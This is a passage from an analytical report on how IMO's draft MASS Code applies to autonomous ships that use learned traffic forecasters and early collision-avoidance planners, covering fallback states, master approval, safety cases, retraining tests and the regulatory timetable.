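The concept includes an operational envelope, which defines the area, weather and traffic in which the whole ship can operate safely. IMO's template suggests a limit on the number of ships within six nautical miles. That distance suits ordinary collision avoidance, but a planner that acts early responds to ships more than 8 miles away, so its limit should cover a wider radius, perhaps 15 miles.

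Each system also has its own operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for, and should be able to detect when it has left them. For a forecaster trained on past traffic, the domain would include the region, seasons and ship types in the training data. A program can easily check the ship's position and the date, but detecting that a target is behaving unlike any ship in the training data is much harder.

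A system can leave its domain without endangering the ship. If ice changes the usual routes, the ship can switch off the early planner and rely on ordinary collision avoidance, a degraded state under the Code. If the whole ship leaves its envelope, for instance because its radar fails in fog, it should enter a predefined fallback state, such as slowing down or anchoring.

The fallback state must be chosen with care because slowing down can itself cause a collision. Suppose the own ship is heading north at 15 knots and will cross one mile ahead of an eastbound ship, also sailing at 15 knots. If a fault makes the own ship slow to 10 knots when it is 2 miles from the crossing point, the other ship still has 3 miles to go, and both will arrive there 12 minutes later. The Code therefore recommends assessing the risk of every fallback state and providing more than one if the assessment shows a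 need.

The applicant then assesses the risks of the design and proposes a plan for testing it. Once the flag state has approved both, the tests can begin. The Code recommends simulation or model tests before full-scale trials, but simulation should not replace those trials.

The flag state can issue a provisional certificate for the trials if the individual systems have passed their tests and it has accepted any simulation results. The certificate is valid for a set area and period, during which the ship should have extra safeguards, such as a different division of work between crew and software. The final certificate follows a full survey. Each remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for every ship it operates.

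IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records doubt about whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue provisional certificates. The adopted text assigns the task to "the Administration", which in SOLAS means the flag state. One country insisted on its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters, so a provisional certificate may not be enough for a trial off another country's coast.

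### What the Code requires of a forecast

Under the Code, an autonomous navigation system should continuously analyse the situation and "project or predict future statuses". Like the definition of situational awareness, this provision doesn't specify how far ahead to predict, so a program that only calculates DCPA and TCPA could satisfy it. The Code is meant to be technology-neutral, so it neither requires nor favours longer forecasts learned from past traffic.

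The provisions on avoiding collisions fit proactive avoidance better. The system should base its actions on what is necessary to avoid "the risk of a collision", and an early change is meant to prevent that risk from arising. Its actions also shouldn't lead to another situation with an intolerable risk to any ship, and the Code sets no time limit on this condition. In the earlier example, slowing for one target led to a near-collision with another 36 minutes later. A planner with a 30-minute forecast would have violated the condition without predicting the near-collision.

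Intolerable risk is defined only as risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable, which is circular. The applicant and the flag state will have to agree on a threshold, such as a minimum passing distance and the probability of keeping it.

Avoiding action must also follow the COLREGs. A course change made before a give-way duty begins can hardly breach that duty. But if the applicant describes a 5-degree turn as collision avoidance, the flag state may object that Rule 8 calls for changes large enough for other vessels to notice. The applicant could instead describe the turn as part of following the route, but then the master may have to approve it.

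### The master and the voyage plan

When a person supplies the voyage plan, the system should not be able to modify it without the master's approval. However, the system may follow the planned route "within the predefined limits of allowable deviation". IMO's text does not specify which of these provisions applies to an early detour.

In the 15-knot crossing from the earlier sections, an 11-degree turn half an hour before the ships would collide takes the own ship 1.4 miles off its route by the time they would have collided, as far as a 33-degree turn ten minutes before. Nobody would expect a ship to wait for a new voyage plan before making the later turn, which the COLREGs require. It would be odd to demand one for the earlier turn, although that turn is optional and leaves time to ask for one.

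If the master took five minutes to approve a single request, the necessary speed reduction would rise only slightly, from 2.6 knots to 3.1. But the Suzaku made 107 avoidance manoeuvres in about 20 hours, and a master who had to approve early changes that often could not sleep. On a conventional ship, the officers on watch handle such decisions. According to IMO, the Committee saw no need at this stage for separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks, so it is unclear whether an officer or remote operator could approve a modified plan.

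The most practical solution is probably to agree on limits before departure. The master could approve a corridor extending 1.5 miles to each side of the route, wherever the water is safe, and a speed reduction of up to 3.5 knots. Within these limits, the early planner would be carrying out the approved plan, though it should still alert the master when it needs to leave the planned route. It would need the master's approval to exceed the limits.

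The master is responsible for the result in either case. A master can work from a remote operations centre but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, with only one responsible at a time. Crew and remote operators who manage the ship should always be ready to take over its autonomous functions, and should have ample time and information to do so.

Working from an advanced draft of the code, Friedman (2026) argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that required human oversight conflicts with the definition of an autonomous ship, and questions whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. The conflict is smaller than she suggests, because a system can choose its own actions while a person remains able to stop it. But her objection is stronger if "always prepared" means that someone must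 watch continuously. An officer who needs ten minutes to reach the bridge would then not qualify, even if the forecast gave a 30-minute warning.

### What learned software has to demonstrate

The Code's chapters on system design and software cover all programs and don't mention machine learning. Applicants therefore have to work out how the general principles apply to a trained network.

Testing should cover the components, their integration and the whole system, and continue throughout the software's life. Data sources should be open to audit. The developer of a forecaster should therefore be able to show which AIS records it used for training and how it cleaned them, since cleaning can remove unusual cases such as drifting ships.

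Software should also be free of unintended bias, including bias between types of ship. A forecasting model's uncertainty estimates can be much less reliable for some ships than for others, as they were for passenger ships in Murray and Perera's 2020 study. A flag state should therefore ask for results by ship type.

The Code calls for software to be "transparent and explainable" in all its decision-making. This could mean that the system must give a reason for each manoeuvre, which is difficult for a learned policy. It could also mean that the developer must document how the system works and was built. The next sentence in IMO's text supports the second reading, because it says the purpose is to ensure that relevant personnel understand the technology, its development and its operation.

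The provision on control may be harder for a learned policy to meet, because operators should be able to verify the accuracy of the system's output at any time. They can check a separate forecaster by comparing its earlier predictions with where the targets went, but a learned policy may not contain a forecast. In that case, the operators would see the own ship slow down but could only judge afterwards whether that had been sensible.

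Ships should store enough data to reconstruct automated decisions and keep it for at least 30 days. With 20 targets an hour, a ship under way for the whole period would collect 14,400 forecasts. That is plenty to find common errors, but not to compare summer with winter. An operator who wants to detect gradual changes in traffic should keep the forecasts for at least a year.

### A safety case for an early-acting ship

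The documents required for approval could together make up a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a crewed container ship that sails a fixed coastal route at 15 knots might have a forecaster like Murray and Perera's, an early planner that makes small changes only while targets are more than 8 miles away, and a separate encounter planner that can work from radar alone.

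| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The ship makes small changes only before encounter duties begin | Range, DCPA and TCPA at each change, and the flag state's agreement to the 8-mile limit |
| Forecasts and their stated uncertainty are accurate enough on this route | Forecasts stored at sea and checked 30 minutes later, with separate results for junctions and ship types |
| The ship stops using a forecast that has become unreliable | Tests with drifting ships, false AIS positions and missing data |
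| Early changes reduce the overall risk of collision | Simulations of the same traffic with and without them, followed by randomised voyages |
| The encounter planner copes when an early change fails | Tests that start from the situations such failures leave behind, without AIS |
| The master can understand and cancel a change in time | Simulator exercises with working masters |
| The other claims remain true after retraining | An agreed acceptance test for each new model |

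No experiment can prove that the 8-mile limit is right, because it is an interpretation of the COLREGs. The flag state has to accept or reject it, and a court could later disagree.

The claim about overall risk is the hardest to support with data. In the invented results from the section on simulation, the early planner reduced the number of voyages with an encounter from 200 to 80, but it had caused 30 of those 80 itself. If an encounter that it causes is $k$ times as likely to end in a collision as an ordinary one, the new risk relative to the old is

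$$\frac{50+30k}{200}.$$

The risk falls by 60% with $k=1$ but does not improve with $k=5$. Above $k=5$, the ship is less safe than before, despite having far fewer encounters. The applicant must therefore show how dangerous the new encounters are as well as how many there are.

Retraining could invalidate much of this evidence. Under the Code, the ship needs an additional survey after major modifications, which may include software updates that could affect compatibility, security or stability. New network weights might change the forecasts without affecting any of these. The operator should also re-evaluate the concept of operations after any software change, but that document could remain accurate even if the new model is worse.

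It would be safer to agree on an acceptance test for retrained models at the first approval. A retrained model could run in the background alongside the old one, forecasting the same targets, before it influences the ship's course. If 5% of the old model's forecasts have dangerously large errors, the operator would need about 8,100 forecasts from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6%. At 20 forecasts an hour, that would take about 17 days under way, or longer if the same ships appeared repeatedly. A learned policy would need more extensive tests, because retraining can change the manoeuvres themselves.

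### The safety expected of a conventional ship

The Code's basic standard is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", but it gives no number. The word "expected" suggests that the standard is how safe a ship would be if a competent crew followed the rules. The standard could also be read as the average collision rate of crewed ships, but this would be less strict, since the average includes ships whose crews kept no proper lookout. That rate is also too low for a trial to establish that a new system matches it.

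An average collision rate can also hide large differences between waters. Suppose crewed ships have one collision per million hours in the open ocean and 11 per million near the coast, where they spend a tenth of their time. Their average is two per million. An autonomous ship with 0.1 in the open ocean and 19 near the coast would have almost the same average, so it could meet the standard while being much more dangerous to coastal traffic.

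*Challenges and Solutions to COLREGs on MASS Ethical Issues* proposes a stricter comparison, in which an autonomous ship should be at least as safe as a conventional one and capable of every avoidance and preventive measure available to it. This would prevent good performance in the open ocean from compensating for poor performance near ports. But it could also exclude a ship that lacks one human ability and more than makes up for it with another, such as earlier detection.

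The Code takes a middle course, in which applicants show that they meet its goals for each function and add a risk assessment agreed with the flag state. For an early planner, a sensible approach would be to require it to be at least as safe as a competent crew in each type of water and each type of encounter, but to allow different means of achieving this.

Without a numerical safety threshold, flag states may set different standards. Some delegations at IMO also pointed out that many developing countries lack the technical expertise to oversee autonomous ships. A certificate lapses when a ship changes flag, and the new flag state should issue another only when it is fully satisfied. This makes it harder for an owner to get approval from a lenient state and then move the ship to another flag, but the owner could still register the ship with a lenient state and stay there.

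### Whether software can show good seamanship

Rule 2 of the COLREGs legally requires the precautions of ordinary seamanship. The rule applies to the vessel, owner, master and crew, so a court would ask whether someone neglected a precaution that the circumstances required, and wouldn't need to decide whether a program has seamanship. The master might have neglected one by leaving the early planner on in unsuitable traffic, or the owner by installing a forecaster trained on the wrong region.

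He describes good seamanship as a question of fact that depends on all the circumstances. Officers should also watch ships that pose no danger yet, because one of them may turn to avoid a third ship and create a risk of collision with their own. If that is ordinary practice, anticipation is already part of the legal standard, and a program that only assumes ships will hold their present courses may not meet it.

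He also sent questionnaires to about 30 masters, officers, pilots, lawyers and officials, asking what they would do if a collision in a narrow channel seemed unavoidable. Some masters of large tankers would rather hit the other vessel than run aground, while junior officers preferred grounding. He concludes that IMO should not apply the COLREGs directly to autonomous ships until it has fully considered their safety. But disagreement in such an extreme case is a weak reason to suspend the rules in ordinary traffic, where crewed ships need to know what an autonomous ship will do. The MASS Code requires compliance with the COLREGs.

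Putting numbers into the COLREGs would make compliance easier to program. In *Autonomous ships and the collision avoidance regulations*, Hannaford, Maes and Van Hassel (2022) asked 223 licensed deck officers to compare existing rules with amended versions. One amendment defined risk of collision by a DCPA of half a mile and a TCPA of six minutes. Others required turns of at least 15 degrees, or action at 2 miles in open water.

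The researchers conclude from the responses that the COLREGs should not be quantified. But officers could choose only between the existing text and one proposed version, so some may have objected only to the particular numbers. Two miles is half the average distance at which the navigators surveyed by Zarzycki and colleagues would start to turn in open water. In the 15-knot crossing, a six-minute limit would mean no risk existed until the ships were 2.1 miles apart. A proactive system could then count as having acted before any risk arose, even if it had waited far too long.

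For now, the best evidence of good seamanship is probably experienced mariners' judgement of recorded tracks. They should also see tracks on which the ship kept its course and speed, because unnecessary manoeuvres can be poor seamanship too. If long forecasts become common, ordinary practice may change, and an owner might have to explain why a ship did not act on a conflict that its computer had predicted half an hour earlier.

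### Classification societies, national rules and the timetable

A flag state can issue the certificates itself or leave this to an organisation it recognises, usually a classification society. Kei (2026), a vice-president of the American Bureau of Shipping, describes in *MASS Momentum* a shift from fully unmanned ships towards supervised autonomy that still relies on people. The MASS Code also refers to the classification societies' joint requirements for computer-based systems. These apply to shipboard computers in general, so meeting them would not show that a forecaster predicts ships' movements accurately.

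Governments decide matters that technical rules can't settle, such as whether a ship may sail with nobody on the bridge. Norwegian law kept people on the bridge of the Yara Birkeland even as its crew shrank. British guidance is voluntary. According to Hannaford and colleagues, the UK code of practice recommends that autonomous ships manoeuvre within an appropriate interpretation of the COLREGs and keep a safe course and speed during failures.

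In the fallback example above, keeping course and speed would have prevented the collision that slowing down caused, but doing so near a shoal could put the ship aground. IMO's approach of preparing several fallback states is more flexible, but the system then has to choose the right one while part of it has failed.

Friedman warns that an autonomous ship could threaten a coastal state's security by unintentionally gathering information, in which case the ship's passage through territorial waters would no longer count as innocent under the law of the sea. Recording AIS broadcasts to retrain a forecaster seems unlikely to cause this problem, but storing camera images of a naval port might.

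IMO (2026) plans to develop a mandatory version of the Code from 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested bringing the Code into force in 2036. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption and may reconsider it later.

Until then, governments are to collect evidence in an experience-building phase. In May 2026, the working group ran out of time to discuss a framework for this phase and left the task to the Committee's next session, MSC 112. The U.S. Coast Guard expects that session to finalise the framework. The session is scheduled for 14 to 18 December, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026), so it had not yet begun in early December.

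The session's draft tasks include a reporting template and specifications for a shared data repository. Japan has proposed a standard feedback form, while other delegations want to limit the reporting burden. For proactive avoidance, the most useful entries would be each early manoeuvre, the target's range at the time, the predicted and actual passing distances, and any intervention by the crew. If ships report only accidents and near misses, the reports will not distinguish a ship that prevented many encounters from one that met no traffic.
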